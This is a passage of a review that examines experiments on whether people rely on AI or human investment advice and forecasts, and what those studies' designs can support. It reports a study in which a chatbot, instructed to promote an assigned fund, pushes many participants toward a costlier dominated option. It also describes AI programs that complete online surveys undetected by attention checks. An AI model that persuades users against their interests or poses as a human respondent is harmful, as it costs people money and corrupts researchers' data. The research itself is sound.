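Hanaki and colleagues' students valued an algorithm about as highly as experts, while Stradi and Verdickt's investors found AI less credible than analysts. The choice of human forecasters may explain some of this difference. Stradi and Verdickt's investors compared AI with Goldman Sachs, a famous bank, whereas the certified analysts in Hanaki and colleagues' study were anonymous and had seen only a price chart, so they could hardly use their knowledge of companies. People may also think a computer is better suited to extending a line by 30 days than to judging the economy for a year. And the students in Osaka may have different views from American investors with an average age of 42.

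Neither study gave people information about performance before their first responses, so such information can't explain those responses, but it could have affected later ones. In the second Osaka experiment, students raised their bids for the algorithm after it had improved their forecasts, and lowered them after doing well without it. Their bids for the experts didn't clearly change in either situation.

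The result also depends on the measure used. In that experiment, shift rates showed a preference for experts, but bids showed no preference between the sources.

A student can have good reason to bid the same amount for an expert's forecast and an algorithm's, yet rely more on the expert's. Suppose the student's typical error is 8%, the expert's is 4.9%, and their errors have a correlation of 0.5. The weighting formula gives the expert's forecast a weight of 0.91, which reduces the student's error to 4.9%. If an algorithm has a typical error of 6.1%, and its errors are uncorrelated with the student's, its forecast gets a weight of only 0.63 but reduces the student's error by the same amount. The student should therefore pay the same for either forecast but move further towards the expert's. Nobody measured whether the students thought of the sources this way.

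The shift rates also come only from students who bid enough to buy a forecast, and they leave out movements away from the forecast or beyond it. They don't measure how much someone who bid nothing would have relied on a free forecast.

### The label and the writing

In Stradi and Verdickt's experiments, the forecast had the same wording under every label. In practice, an AI system and a financial planner would probably write differently, and readers may react to the writing. Kapadia, Chandrasekharan and Saha (2026) varied the writing style and the label separately in *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice*. Another 2026 paper by the same team, *Trustworthy FinAInce*, appears to report the same experiment, so the two count as one piece of evidence.

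The 285 American participants each read advice on four personal-finance decisions. The advice was neutral and analytical (the AI style), structured around financial principles (the expert style) or informal and drawn from experience (the style of an online forum). All versions of a piece of advice contained the same facts, figures and recommendation. Of the participants, 100 saw correct source labels, 92 saw no labels and 93 saw wrong ones.

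Participants rated the expert style above the AI style on nine of ten scales, by 0.20 to 0.47 standard deviations, small to moderate differences. Those who saw no labels still preferred the expert style on eight scales, so the label can't be the main reason for the preference. Correct labels added little to the preference. When AI-style advice was labelled as human, people rated it 0.42 standard deviations higher on both quality and fit to the situation, but their trust in it and their intention to rely on it didn't clearly change.

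An AI wrote the AI-style advice, and the researchers then wrote the other two versions by hand, so some of the expert style's advantage may come from careful editing. Participants rated the advice's quality, their trust in it and how much they intended to rely on it, but they made no financial decisions of their own. Style, label and type of decision together explained only about 10–15% of the variation in these ratings.

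These results suggest that if people dislike how an AI writes, hiding its identity wouldn't remove their preference for experts. When a forecast is only a number, such as a share price of 104, style can hardly matter, and people may have only the label to judge it by.

### Attitudes people bring with them

In *When algorithms and human experts contradict, whom do users follow?*, Pal, Chua and Banerjee (2025) gave 804 people contradictory investment recommendations from an algorithm and a human expert. People were more inclined to follow the algorithm if they viewed algorithms favourably, and likewise for human experts. The researchers did not assign these attitudes at random, which makes the study a quasi-experiment, so something else about the people could explain the link.

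People who were more willing to take risks reported a stronger intention to follow a recommendation from either source. The two recommendations contradicted each other, so nobody could follow both, and this looks more like a general readiness to invest than trust in a source. To find out which source people would follow, researchers would need to randomly assign the recommendations to the sources and have people choose between them with money at stake.

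*Super-intelligence or Superstition?* (Lee, Amores and colleagues, 2024) compared AI with astrology and a personality test rather than with a human expert. Its 238 participants played a simulated investment game and then read invented predictions about their own investing, supposedly based on one of these three sources. People rated the astrology predictions 0.66 points less valid than the AI ones on a seven-point scale, and the personality predictions about the same as the AI ones. People who received negative predictions rated them 1.19 points less valid than people who received positive ones, a larger difference than any between the labels.

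People who believed the astrology predictions also tended to believe the AI ones. Lee and colleagues interpret this as a kind of superstition about AI. But every participant rated all three sources, and some people give high ratings to almost anything, which would produce the same correlation. The predictions were also about the participants, not the market, so flattery may matter much less when people judge a share-price forecast.

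### Is preferring a human a bias?

Each participant sees the forecast under only one label and doesn't know that others see the same forecast under a different one, so the source is evidence about how good the forecast is. If someone has reason to think that Goldman Sachs analysts forecast better than an unnamed AI model, they should move further towards the analysts' forecast. A difference in response therefore isn't necessarily a bias, even though the forecast is equally likely to be right under every label. Stradi and Verdickt didn't tell people how accurate either source was, so by Hullman and colleagues' standard their results can't show that anyone relied on AI too little.

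The differences in reliance also imply only modest differences in how precise people believe the forecasters are. If people's errors are unrelated to the forecaster's, a learning rate of 0.52 means they treat the analysts as about 10% more precise than themselves, and a rate of 0.47 means they treat analysts who use AI as about 12% less precise. Neither belief is obviously unreasonable, since almost nobody can forecast this market.

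*Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports an experiment outside finance that shows a clearer bias. Participants judged the logic of comments, some of which contained fallacies. The average rating for fallacious comments was 3.35 with a human label, 2.48 with an AI label and 2.35 with no label. These figures cover only participants who correctly remembered their label, but the full sample gave similar results. The author's identity should not have mattered, because participants could read the whole argument and a fallacy is equally bad whoever commits it.

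Compared with no label, the human label raised those ratings and the AI label barely changed them. Stradi and Verdickt's main experiment had no unlabelled group, so participants' apparent distrust of AI could equally be extra trust in Goldman Sachs.

In finance, knowing the source can be useful because human and AI advice may differ in quality. *Financial advice behavior* (Baeckström and Matkovskyy, 2025) compares the portfolios that professional advisers and language models recommend. According to King's College London's *AI investment advice may sacrifice returns without reducing risk*, investors shouldn't treat "AI advice" as one consistent product, and each model needs its own tests. The findings come mainly from hypothetical cases about wealthy investors, so they can't justify a general preference for humans. They suggest, however, that the label "AI" is vague and leaves people guessing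 what kind of model they are dealing with.

People may also use the label to judge who is responsible for the forecast. Stradi and Verdickt's participants rated AI as about equally capable of forecasting as Goldman Sachs's analysts, but slightly less trustworthy. Unlike a bank, an "advanced AI model" with no named owner has no reputation to protect and no clients who can complain. But human advisers can have conflicts of interest. Hanaki and colleagues cite an experiment by Holzmeister and others in which people preferred to delegate investments to an algorithm, then to experts whose pay was aligned with the client's interests, and last to experts on a fixed fee.

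Researchers could separate these reasons by giving both sources the same long record of accuracy and randomly varying whether a named firm accepts responsibility for the forecast. If people still relied more on the human when the records and the responsibility were the same, that would be much stronger evidence of bias.

What counts as a bias also depends on what people stand to lose. A participant paid only for accuracy should care whether someone is responsible for the forecast only if that makes it more accurate. Even when the AI and the adviser are equally accurate, someone investing their savings has another reason to care, because they might be compensated for negligent advice.

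## Testing whether the results carry over to investment choices

Someone who enters a final forecast in a survey hasn't bought anything, whereas an investor can lose money. The advice in the experiments also differs from what many people now get. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys in which around half of American and British adults said they used language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, for financial guidance. A chatbot gives reasons and answers questions, but most participants in the forecasting experiments saw only a number or a sentence.

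The advice people get from a chatbot also depends on what they choose to ask. Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 Americans to write requests for financial advice and ran them through OpenAI's GPT-5.2. Men's requests led to advice to put more money in diversified share funds than women's requests did. About two thirds of that gap came from differences in what men and women wrote, and the rest from the model's response to the stated gender. Most experiments remove such differences by giving everyone in a group the same advice.

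### How much of a recommendation reaches a pension

In *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. All had a workplace pension in which they bore the investment risk themselves. They saw each product's past returns and risk, chose a portfolio, then saw an AI's recommended portfolio beside their own and could revise their choice. A computer simulated how their portfolio would grow until they reached 60, and the result determined their bonus, which ranged from 500 to 30,000 won (the maximum was roughly $22).

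The recommendations came from two OpenAI models that were current in spring 2024. The researchers gave each model the same product table 100 times and used its most common answer. GPT-4 Turbo's answer was aggressive, with half the money in two high-risk products, while GPT-4o's was conservative, with 40% in the two safest. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to see one of these recommendations, with or without a short paragraph of reasons.

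This design lets researchers measure pass-through, the share of the difference between two recommendations that appears in people's final choices. Suppose one group in a share-price task sees a forecast of 104, a similar group sees 114, and their final forecasts average 108 and 111.7. The advice differed by 10 and the answers by 3.7, so pass-through is 37%. The shift rate can include changes that people would have made anyway after a second look at the chart. Pass-through excludes those changes because both groups get a second look and only the advice differs.

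A portfolio consists of eleven numbers, so Choi and colleagues first turn it into a position on a line between the two recommendations. Write A for the aggressive recommendation, C for the conservative one and P for any portfolio, each as a list of eleven percentages. Then

position of P = [(A − C) · (P − C)] / [(A − C) · (A − C)]

The dot means multiplying the two lists product by product and adding up the results. The conservative recommendation has position 0 and the aggressive one has position 1. For these two recommendations, the bottom of the fraction is 1,350. Suppose a participant moves 10% of the balance from the safest product to the one that makes up 30% of the aggressive recommendation. The aggressive recommendation puts 10 percentage points less in the safest product than the conservative one does, and 25 points more in the other product, so the move adds 10 × 10 + 10 × 25 =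 350 to the top of the fraction. The participant's position rises by 350 / 1,350, or about 0.26.

Pass-through is the difference between the two groups' average final positions, adjusted for where people started. Choi and colleagues estimate it at 0.368 (95% confidence interval 0.303 to 0.433), so about 37% of the difference between the recommendations carried over to people's final portfolios.

The aggressive recommendation had an expected return 3.1 percentage points a year higher than the conservative one, and its volatility was 6.3 points higher. People who saw the aggressive recommendation ended up with 1.2 points more expected return and 2.1 points more volatility than people who saw the conservative one. The recommendation people happened to see therefore changed how much risk they took, but it did not detectably change their Sharpe ratio, which measures extra return per unit of risk.

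The advice a real user sees can also depend on chance. GPT-4 Turbo gave its most common answer in only 32 of 100 attempts, and GPT-4o in only 16.

After seeing the advice, 81% of participants revised their portfolios, and 95% of those moved towards it. Those who revised covered about half the distance to the advice on average. The average falls to 0.41 of the distance when people who changed nothing are counted as zero. This differs slightly from the pass-through estimate because it measures each person's movement along their own path to the advice instead of along the line between the two recommendations.

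Pass-through was 41% with reasons and 32% without, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.179). By a rough calculation, the confidence interval for the difference runs from −4 to 22 points, so reasons may have helped a good deal or not at all. One fixed paragraph also gives people much less information than a conversation in which they can ask about their own doubts.

Overconfidence may explain some of the resistance. Of the participants, 27% believed their first portfolio had both a higher expected return and lower risk than the recommended one, but only 3% had such a portfolio. People who wrongly believed this changed their portfolios as much as others did, but closed only about 14% of the gap between their first portfolio and the recommended one, compared with 26% for everyone else. The researchers asked about these beliefs after the final choice, so some people may have been justifying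 a decision they had already made.

The experiment can't show whether 37% was too little or too much, because cautious and daring people have good reason to hold different portfolios. It also gave advice only once. Someone who received the same recommendation every year and closed 37% of the remaining gap each time would close 90% of the original gap in five years. Choukhmane and colleagues simulate savers who follow the advice in full every year, and nearly all of them own shares and have more than $10,000 in savings by the age of 30. Whether real savers would do the same depends on whether they keep moving toward the recommendations after the first piece of advice.

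### A choice with one right answer

Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, designed a choice in which one option was better for everyone who faced it. Participants received 100 units of experimental money in each of six periods. They first decided how much to put into an index fund each period, and the rest went into an account that paid no interest. They then chose between two providers whose funds tracked the same invented index. Provider A charged 2 units per purchase and took 9% of the final value, while provider B charged 6 units and took 3%.

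For someone investing 45 units each time, provider A leaves (45 − 2) × 0.91 = 39.1 units after fees, before any growth, and provider B leaves (45 − 6) × 0.97 = 37.8. For someone investing 100 units, the figures are 89.2 and 91.2. Both funds grow or shrink by the same percentage, so the provider that leaves less after fees is the worse choice whatever the market does. Economists call such an option "dominated". Provider A is better for investments of up to 66 units, and provider B for 67 or more.

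A dominated option gives a clean measure of over-reliance because neither a taste for risk nor an opinion about the market can justify choosing it. Participants also had all the information needed to work out the right answer, as Hullman and colleagues' standard requires. The researchers could therefore count both how often people followed bad advice and how often they rejected good advice.

Some participants chose a fund alone, while others had to exchange at least one message with an adviser, either a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini or another person. The researchers randomly assigned the fund that the adviser would promote. They instructed the chatbot to promote the assigned fund, and it had access to the fees and the amount the participant was investing. Human advisers earned £2.50 if the participant chose the assigned fund.

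| Adviser | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted it | Chose the better fund when the adviser promoted the worse one |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, presented neutrally | 87% | 34% |
| Chatbot, presented as the bank's | 90% | 35% |
| Ordinary participant | 80% | 49% |
| Professional financial adviser | 82% | 38% |

Without advice, 64% of people chose the better fund. The neutral chatbot raised this by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted the better fund and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. With bad advice, 66% chose the worse fund, but 36% would probably have done so anyway, so the 29-point change better measures the chatbot's influence. This change implies that the bad advice switched at least 46% of the people who would have chosen the better fund to the worse one.

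Following the bad advice was a mistake in that the fees on the screen showed it was wrong, but it may still have been a sensible bet for people who couldn't do the calculation. When the researchers asked the same model to find the better fund without promoting either, it was right 99% of the time, and people who saw the neutral chatbot didn't know its instructions. So the result is better evidence of how much harm a slanted chatbot can do than of how careless its users are.

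People who saw the bank's chatbot had more reason for suspicion, because they knew that another participant, playing the bank, might earn a bonus depending on their choice, though not which fund would earn it. They followed the chatbot about as much as people who had not been warned. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, the warning raised correct choices by 0.8 points, with a confidence interval of roughly −7 to 9. The experiment changed the label and the warning together, so the bank label may have offset some of the suspicion by making the chatbot seem more expert. Greubel and colleagues cite a similar result from Salvi and others, who found that telling shoppers about sponsorship didn't significantly reduce a chatbot's success in selling sponsored products.

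The chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary participants, whether they promoted the better fund or the worse one. The comparison with professional advisers is less certain because only 200 people received the professionals' advice. The chatbots were somewhat more persuasive than the professionals when promoting the better fund, but the difference was significant only at the 10% level, and there was no clear difference for the worse fund. The researchers also ran the treatments one after another instead of randomly assigning people to a type of adviser. Adjusting for differences between the groups barely changed the comparison with ordinary participants.

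Greubel and colleagues found that people sent chatbots and humans similar numbers of messages, usually just one, so longer discussions can't explain the gap. GPT-5 mini gave the chatbots' side of the conversations an average persuasiveness rating of 6.2 out of 9, compared with 4.7 for the humans' side, and adjusting for these ratings removed most of the gap. GPT-5 mini had also written the chatbots' advice, but ratings by Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 gave similar results. Participants always knew whether they were talking to a machine, which may also have contributed to the gap.

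Among people who invested at least 67 units, 88% chose the better fund without advice, but only 48% did when a chatbot promoted the worse one. University of Bayreuth's *How AI Influences Financial Decisions* (2026), a press release about the study, presents this as evidence that AI can mislead financially capable people. These larger investors did score higher on financial literacy than people who invested 66 units or less. But most people in both groups picked provider B when choosing alone, which suggests that many looked for the lower management fee, and B was the better choice only for large investments. Among the smaller investors, only 28% chose correctly alone, and good advice from a chatbot raised that to between 74% and 86%.

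Participants also had little money at stake in the choice of fund. Given the index's average growth, picking the worse fund cost between almost nothing and about 9 pence. Participants may not have worked this out, but anyone who sensed that the difference was small had little reason to check the chatbot's advice. People choosing a fund for 30 years of savings would have much more to lose and might take more care.

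### Bank customers deciding whether to lend

Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran their experiment at two branches of a German savings bank. They first trained a neural network on about a million past personal loans to predict which borrowers would fail to repay. It was right for 73% of the loans not used in training. The AI recommended investing in a loan if the expected payoff was higher than the payoff from keeping the money.

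To produce the human-AI advice, 27 bankers each assessed ten loans, saw the AI's risk ratings and then gave their final recommendations. They did not see whether the AI recommended investing. After they saw the ratings, their agreement with the AI's investment recommendations rose from about 59% to 70%, so the ratings influenced their judgement but did not replace it. For each loan, the researchers used the bankers' most common final recommendation. Involving the bankers did not significantly change the accuracy of the advice.

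In autumn 2021, research assistants recruited customers visiting the branches, and the analysis included 130 of them. For each of ten real past loans, the customers had €100 to invest or keep. They decided once alone and once after receiving advice. They were randomly assigned to receive the AI's advice, the human-AI advice, or the human-AI advice described as coming only from a banker. At least a tenth of the customers would be drawn at random to receive the actual result of one decision.

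Customers given the human-AI advice made final decisions that matched it 15.5 percentage points more often than customers given the AI's advice matched theirs, after adjustment for their first decisions and other differences. On the four of ten loans where the two sources gave identical advice, agreement with that advice went from 69% before customers saw it to 68% after in the AI group, and from 66% to 79% in the human-AI group. Customers who thought the human-AI advice came only from a banker followed it about as much as those who knew an AI had helped.

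Customers who got the human-AI advice also read that the banker's pay was designed to serve their interests, so the descriptions differed in more than the banker's involvement. Yang and colleagues therefore ran an online version with 87 people, in which everyone saw the same recommendations, similar descriptions of the source and a stated accuracy of 70%. The banker's involvement still increased agreement, but by only 7 points. Before learning who would advise them, these participants expected bankers to be right less than 70% of the time, so expecting better forecasts probably wasn't why they followed the banker. Those who felt more emotional trust in their adviser followed the advice more, but they reported this trust after deciding.

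In the bank, the banker's involvement raised agreement by 21.3 points for riskier loans and by 9.4 points for safer ones. Only the increase for riskier loans was significant, and Yang and colleagues conclude that human involvement matters more when an investment is uncertain. But the two increases differ by 12 points, with a rough confidence interval of −5 to 29, so the field results alone don't establish that the banker's effect depended on risk. The online version showed the same pattern.

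Yang and colleagues also report that customers who received human-AI advice had payoffs about 45% higher than those who received AI advice. That estimate is based on the logarithm of the payoff, which gives great weight to avoiding a total loss, so it doesn't mean they earned 45% more euros. Across all three groups, the average payoff per loan fell from €115 before advice to €111 after it.

Advice from either source was right on seven of the ten loans, but it steered customers away from some loans that paid high interest and towards one whose borrower failed to repay. By the researchers' payoff formula, following every AI recommendation would have earned an average of about €107 per loan, and following every human-AI recommendation about €111. Neither average is higher than that of the customers' own first decisions. Payoffs varied less after the advice, which a cautious customer might value.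 Ten other loans could also have produced a different ranking. Still, when some mistakes cost much more than others, the share of correct recommendations is a poor guide to what following them will earn.

### One share over one month

Çelebi (2025), in *AI made executives worse at stock picking*, summarises an experiment published in Harvard Business Review. More than 300 managers and executives saw a recent share price chart for the chip company Nvidia and forecast the price one month ahead. Half of them, chosen at random, then consulted ChatGPT while the other half talked in small groups, and everyone forecast again. The ChatGPT group raised its forecasts by $5.11 on average, and the discussion group lowered them by $2.20. A month later, consulting ChatGPT proved to have made forecasts less accurate, and discussion to have made them more accurate.

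Because assignment was random, the $7.31 gap is good evidence that the two kinds of consultation affected these forecasts differently. The accuracy result is much weaker because everyone forecast the same price on the same date, so the 300 forecasts provide only one test of whether more optimism was a mistake. If Nvidia's price had ended the month high enough, the same revisions would have made the ChatGPT group more accurate and the discussion group less accurate.

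Independent evidence suggests that a chatbot might push such forecasts upwards. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models put too much weight on recent performance and made forecasts that were optimistic compared with past and later returns. Markus' Academy's *ChatGPT's Stock Return Biases* (2026), a summary of a talk by Green, reports that rewording the request reduced this extrapolation only modestly. Nvidia's price had risen steeply, and the version of ChatGPT in the experiment had no live market data, so extrapolation is a plausible explanation. An experiment with many shares, some rising and some falling, could test this.

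The executives who consulted ChatGPT also gave more forecasts with decimals, which the study treated as a sign of overconfidence. But people who copy a chatbot's figure, or average it with their own, often end up with decimals no matter how confident they are.

### Which patterns recur

People moved partway towards advice in the pension task, as they did in the share-price and stock-market experiments. The average shift rate across all participants was 0.41, between the rate of about 0.3 typical of advice studies and the 0.5 among share-price students without practice. Bad advice also drew investors who usually chose correctly alone towards the worse fund, much as the poor tool made the share-price students' forecasts less accurate.

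Preferences between AI and human advisers are as inconsistent for investment choices as in the experiments that varied only the source label. Bank customers followed advice more when a banker was involved, while participants in the fund experiment preferred the chatbot's advice to that of ordinary people. Greubel and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Merkle in which people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's.

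None of these experiments tested whether presenting a tool's accuracy differently changes people's investment choices. The bank told customers that its AI had identified 70% of the borrowers who went on to default, but it didn't vary that figure or describe it as missing 30%. No participants first learned how good their own investment decisions were, although this made a large difference to the students in the share-price experiment. None of the experiments compared a tool with a long record to one with a short record.

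No participant risked their own savings. The bank customers came closest, but they were investing the researchers' money, and people may take more risks with money they have just been given. The closest evidence on how people manage their own savings comes from robo-advisers. Choi and colleagues cite research by Bianchi and Brière on employee saving plans, in which robo-advice led people to pay more attention to their investments and trade more. Toulouse School of Economics' *Do robots make us better investors?* describes how alerts from a robo-adviser prompt investors to reconsider their portfolios. When the researchers simulated giving the robot complete control, performance was only marginally better, so those investors lost little by keeping the final decision.

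## Checking what a study's design allows it to conclude

Headlines about these experiments usually say that people trust AI too little, too much, or less than they trust a person. A few features of an experiment's design largely determine whether it can support such a claim. Readers can usually find these features in the methods section, and the table lists them for ten of the experiments.

| Study | Sample | Date | Pay | Own answer first | AI forecast shown | Matched non-AI group |
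|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tse and colleagues | 288 students | December 2020 | For accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yang and colleagues | 130 bank customers | Autumn 2021 | At least one in ten paid | Yes | Yes | Partly: a banker helped by the AI |
| He and colleagues | 281 online participants | Published 2023 | For accuracy | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stradi and Verdickt | 1,800 American investors | August 2024 | Prizes for five people | Yes | A bank's forecast with an AI label | Yes |
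| Herold and colleagues | 810 online participants | April–May 2025 | For accuracy | No | No, only past hits and misses | Yes |
| Hunsicker and colleagues | 468 online participants | Published 2025 | Hypothetical choice | No | No | No |
| Hanaki and colleagues | 311 students | Published 2026 | For accuracy | Yes | Only to buyers | Yes |
| Choi and colleagues | 400 employees | Published 2026 | By simulated pension | Yes | Yes | No |
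| Greubel and colleagues | Online participants | Published 2026 | By fund value | No | Yes, as a chatbot's advice | Human advisers, not randomly assigned |
| Kamada and colleagues (wording) | 91 crowdworkers | Published 2026 | None | No | No | No, only an older published sample |

### The decision and the comparison

A study can support a claim about reliance only if participants saw a forecast that could have changed their answers. If they answer before seeing the forecast, researchers can measure how much they change their answers afterward. Kamada and colleagues' participants neither gave a first answer nor then saw a forecast, so their choices are evidence about how people respond to stated odds. A low price for a gamble doesn't show that people disbelieved the odds. Researchers can judge reliance as "too much" or "too little" only if participants had enough information to find the best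 answer.

Another check is whether the tool performed as described. Tse and colleagues told students that the good tool missed by 4.9% and the poor one by 18.4%. On the charts in the two main tasks, the good tool missed by 5.9% and 6.9%, and the poor one by 12.4% and 13.4%. Students who believed the instructions therefore expected a much larger difference between the tools than there was. We should use the stated figures to judge whether students' decisions were sensible, and the actual figures to work out how much those decisions hurt their results.

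If all the advice in an experiment comes from an AI, the experiment can show that people ignore good advice, but not that they ignore it because it came from an AI. In the pension experiment, people only partly followed an AI's recommendations. A human planner giving the same recommendations might have had more or less influence. To show that a response is specific to AI, researchers need a comparison group that differs only in being told that the advice came from another source.

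Comparing new data with an older published sample is cheaper than recruiting a control group, but it can't replace one. Kamada and colleagues compared their American crowdworkers, who read about AIs, with Ruggeri and colleagues' international sample, who had read about ordinary gambles. Suppose 60% of the older sample chose the riskier option and 50% of the new sample did. The AI description might have lowered the figure by ten points, but crowdworkers might also be more cautious than other people, or people in general might have become more cautious since the first study. Because the description, sample and date all differed, the comparison can't show how much each contributed to the gap.

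Finding no difference has the same problem, because an AI label could raise the figure by ten points while differences between the samples lowered it by ten. Differences between samples can be large enough to hide a label's effect. Two of Stradi and Verdickt's samples saw almost the same AI label, yet they differed from each other more than the human and AI groups did within any one experiment.

Even when a study includes a human comparison group, the humans and the AI may give different advice. In the fund experiment, chatbots and human advisers wrote their own messages. The results can therefore support the claim that these chatbots were more persuasive than ordinary people, but not that people give the same words more weight when they come from a chatbot.

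### What a careless answer costs

Researchers call a task "incentivised" whether it pays a lot or almost nothing, but a reader can work out how much a careless answer costs on average. Herold and colleagues paid £0.75 for a correct answer to one of 24 choices, so each wrong answer cost about 3 pence on average. In the share-price experiment, each percentage point of error cost 60 yen on the one chart in twenty that counted, or 3 yen on average.

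The effect of real payment on risky choices seems to depend on the sums and the task. In *Risk Aversion and Incentive Effects*, Holt and Laury (2002) asked people to choose between safer and riskier lotteries. People became much more cautious when real prizes were multiplied by 20 or more, but multiplying hypothetical prizes made little difference. In *Framing decisions*, however, Kühberger, Schulte-Mecklenbeck and Perner (2002) found that hypothetical choices matched real ones for both small and large payoffs. Their experiments tested wording, so they are more relevant to the words "correct" and "incorrect" than Holt and Laury's.

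An unpaid question about $8,000 is therefore weak evidence of how much risk people would take with $8,000 of their own. When neither group is paid, a comparison between two wordings is stronger evidence, because any general lack of caution affects both groups. It could still be misleading if people skim because they aren't paid, since people who skim may misread "80% incorrect" as an 80% chance of winning.

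### How many people a claim needs

Power is the chance that a study will detect an effect that really exists, and researchers usually aim for 80%. Suppose a new label raises acceptance from 50% to 60%, and each person makes one decision. At the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

(1.96 + 0.842)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 385

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.842 from the 80% power. Detecting a rise of five points takes about four times as many people.

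A study needs fewer participants if each one makes several decisions, though the reduction is not proportional because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. With ten charts per task and 45 to 50 students per group, Tse and colleagues had about an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.15 in shift rates. A non-significant result from groups of that size does not rule out a difference large enough to matter to a designer.

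Testing whether an effect differs between two subgroups takes about four times as many people as testing for an overall effect of the same size. To show that a label affects women more than men, researchers must estimate its effect on each group and subtract one from the other. Each estimate uses only half the sample, so its variance is twice that of the overall effect, and the variance of the difference is the sum of the two. Detecting a ten-point difference between the effects therefore takes about 3,080 people, compared with 770 for a ten-point overall effect. If the label raises acceptance by ten points among women and five among men, the difference is only five points, and the study needs more than 12,000 people.

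Stradi and Verdickt base their claim that women respond more to AI forecasts on their finding that the AI label's effect on learning rates was 0.13 higher for women than for men (p = 0.014). Those figures imply a standard error of about 0.053, so the experiment had at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the true difference was about 0.15 or larger.

If the true difference were 0.05, the experiment would find a significant difference about one time in six. The estimate would have to be at least 0.10, twice the true difference, to be significant. Significant subgroup results from samples this size are therefore likely to be exaggerated, and the gender result needs a larger study to confirm it.

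Findings about individual differences can also fail to replicate with new participants. In the original share-price experiment, students who made larger practice errors relied more on the good tool, but not on the poor one. When Tse and colleagues repeated the experiment, they found this relationship for the poor tool in the picking task, but not for the good tool. Each of these analyses had fewer than 50 students.

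### Who took part

Tse and colleagues excluded 11 of the 299 students recruited for the original share-price experiment because they finished in under ten minutes, when the session was meant to take 45. The remaining students answered about two thirds of the financial literacy questions correctly, and only about a fifth were studying economics or management. They were probably careful enough for the task, but few would have had much investing experience.

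Hardly any of the experiments tested professionals as users of AI forecasts, and a result from students or crowdworkers doesn't establish how investors in general behave. The nearest evidence comes from the German bankers who saw an AI's risk ratings before making their final recommendations. The difference between professionals and other participants may matter little for reading a price chart. In the bidding experiment, buyers gained slightly more accuracy from the average forecast of other students than from that of certified analysts. The difference may matter more for how people take advice, because professional investors know their own records and may have to justify a decision to clients.

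People may also guess what a study is testing. Kamada and colleagues' participants answered questions in both the "correct" and the "incorrect" wording. Someone who recognises the pair might repeat their earlier answer to seem consistent, which would hide an effect, or change it because they think the new wording calls for a different one. Researchers who randomise the order can check for this by comparing only the answers to the first version each person saw. That requires a larger sample, because it compares different people instead of each person's two answers.

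Some answers in online studies may come from language models rather than people. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, asked crowdworkers to summarise medical abstracts and estimated that between 33% and 46% used a language model. They detected this by recording keystrokes and pasting, and by training a classifier to recognise AI-written text. People often use chatbots to summarise text, so the share is probably lower for questions that take one click to answer.

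But software can now complete a whole survey. *The potential existential threat of large language models to online survey research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of attention checks. Researchers can also hide instructions in a page that only software will read, look for implausible timing, or verify identities. None of these methods is certain to catch a well-designed program. Testing people in a supervised room is safer but costs more.

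If some participants in a study of reliance are AI programs, the data partly measure how one AI responds to another. Suppose a tenth of participants are programs that always accept the forecast, and people's true acceptance rates under two labels are 50% and 60%. The study would find rates of 55% and 64%. Both are too high, and the difference has shrunk from ten points to nine, so detecting it takes about a fifth more participants. This is much less of a worry for the share-price data from December 2020, which predate ChatGPT, than for studies run since its release.

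### A rerun without the "financial advisor" story

Seemingly minor background details can affect a study's results. Tse and colleagues repeated the share-price experiment in August and September 2021 with 252 new students from the same pool. They wanted to check whether students had relied on the algorithm because they were playing advisers whose company had built it, so the new instructions said only that "a robot has been created to forecast future stock prices."

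The researchers compared average shift rates with and without the story for six groups on two tasks, which made 12 comparisons. Eleven showed no significant difference. The exception was in the free task, among students who had the poor tool and had seen only their own practice results. Their shift rate was 0.171 with the story and 0.294 without it (p = 0.034). Even if the story had no effect, 12 independent tests would produce at least one p-value below 0.05 about 46% of the time, so this difference may well be chance. The worry was that the story would raise shift rates, and in this group the rate was lower with the story.

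The rerun is good evidence that the story did not cause the over-reliance on the poor tool. It can't rule out a small effect, because the typical comparison has a margin of error of about 0.1 either way. The students also took part about nine months after the first group, so the groups differed in date as well as story. Randomly giving the story to half the students in a single experiment would have avoided that.

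Among students without practice, the free-task gap between the good and poor tools was 0.046 in the first experiment and 0.093 in the second. A rough pooling of the two gives a gap of 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.01 to 0.14. These students therefore probably did respond to the stated error, which the first experiment alone could not establish. The gap was still far smaller than it should have been under the weighting formula, which gives at least 0.57.

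### When the data were collected

A student who saw a "robot's" forecast in December 2020 had probably never used a chatbot. MIT Sloan (2026) reports that more than half of adults in the United States and the United Kingdom have asked generative AI for financial advice. Many people therefore now bring their own experience of AI to an experiment, even if they did not follow the advice.

*How individuals use generative AI for personal financial management* (Pak, 2026) reports that people most often use language models as a tutor to explain terms and processes, or as a search engine to find information and compare products. Some also ask for personalised advice or emotional support. The forecasting experiments don't cover these uses, so an experiment that shows people a single price forecast may not be a good guide to how they use a chatbot.

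The tools have changed too. Choi and colleagues' recommendations came from models current in spring 2024, while Choukhmane and colleagues tested the advice of GPT-5.2. Doubting a chatbot's investment advice may have been right in 2024 but could be a mistake with a better chatbot. People may also trust a chatbot too much, if its good explanations lead them to expect equally good share-price forecasts.

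Results about source labels are likely to become outdated soonest, because they depend on what people think "AI" means. Results about knowing one's own error should last longer, since people need that information to judge any adviser. Researchers would have to repeat the same experiment with similar people to measure how attitudes have changed.

### Auditing the claim that "people under-rely on accurate AI"

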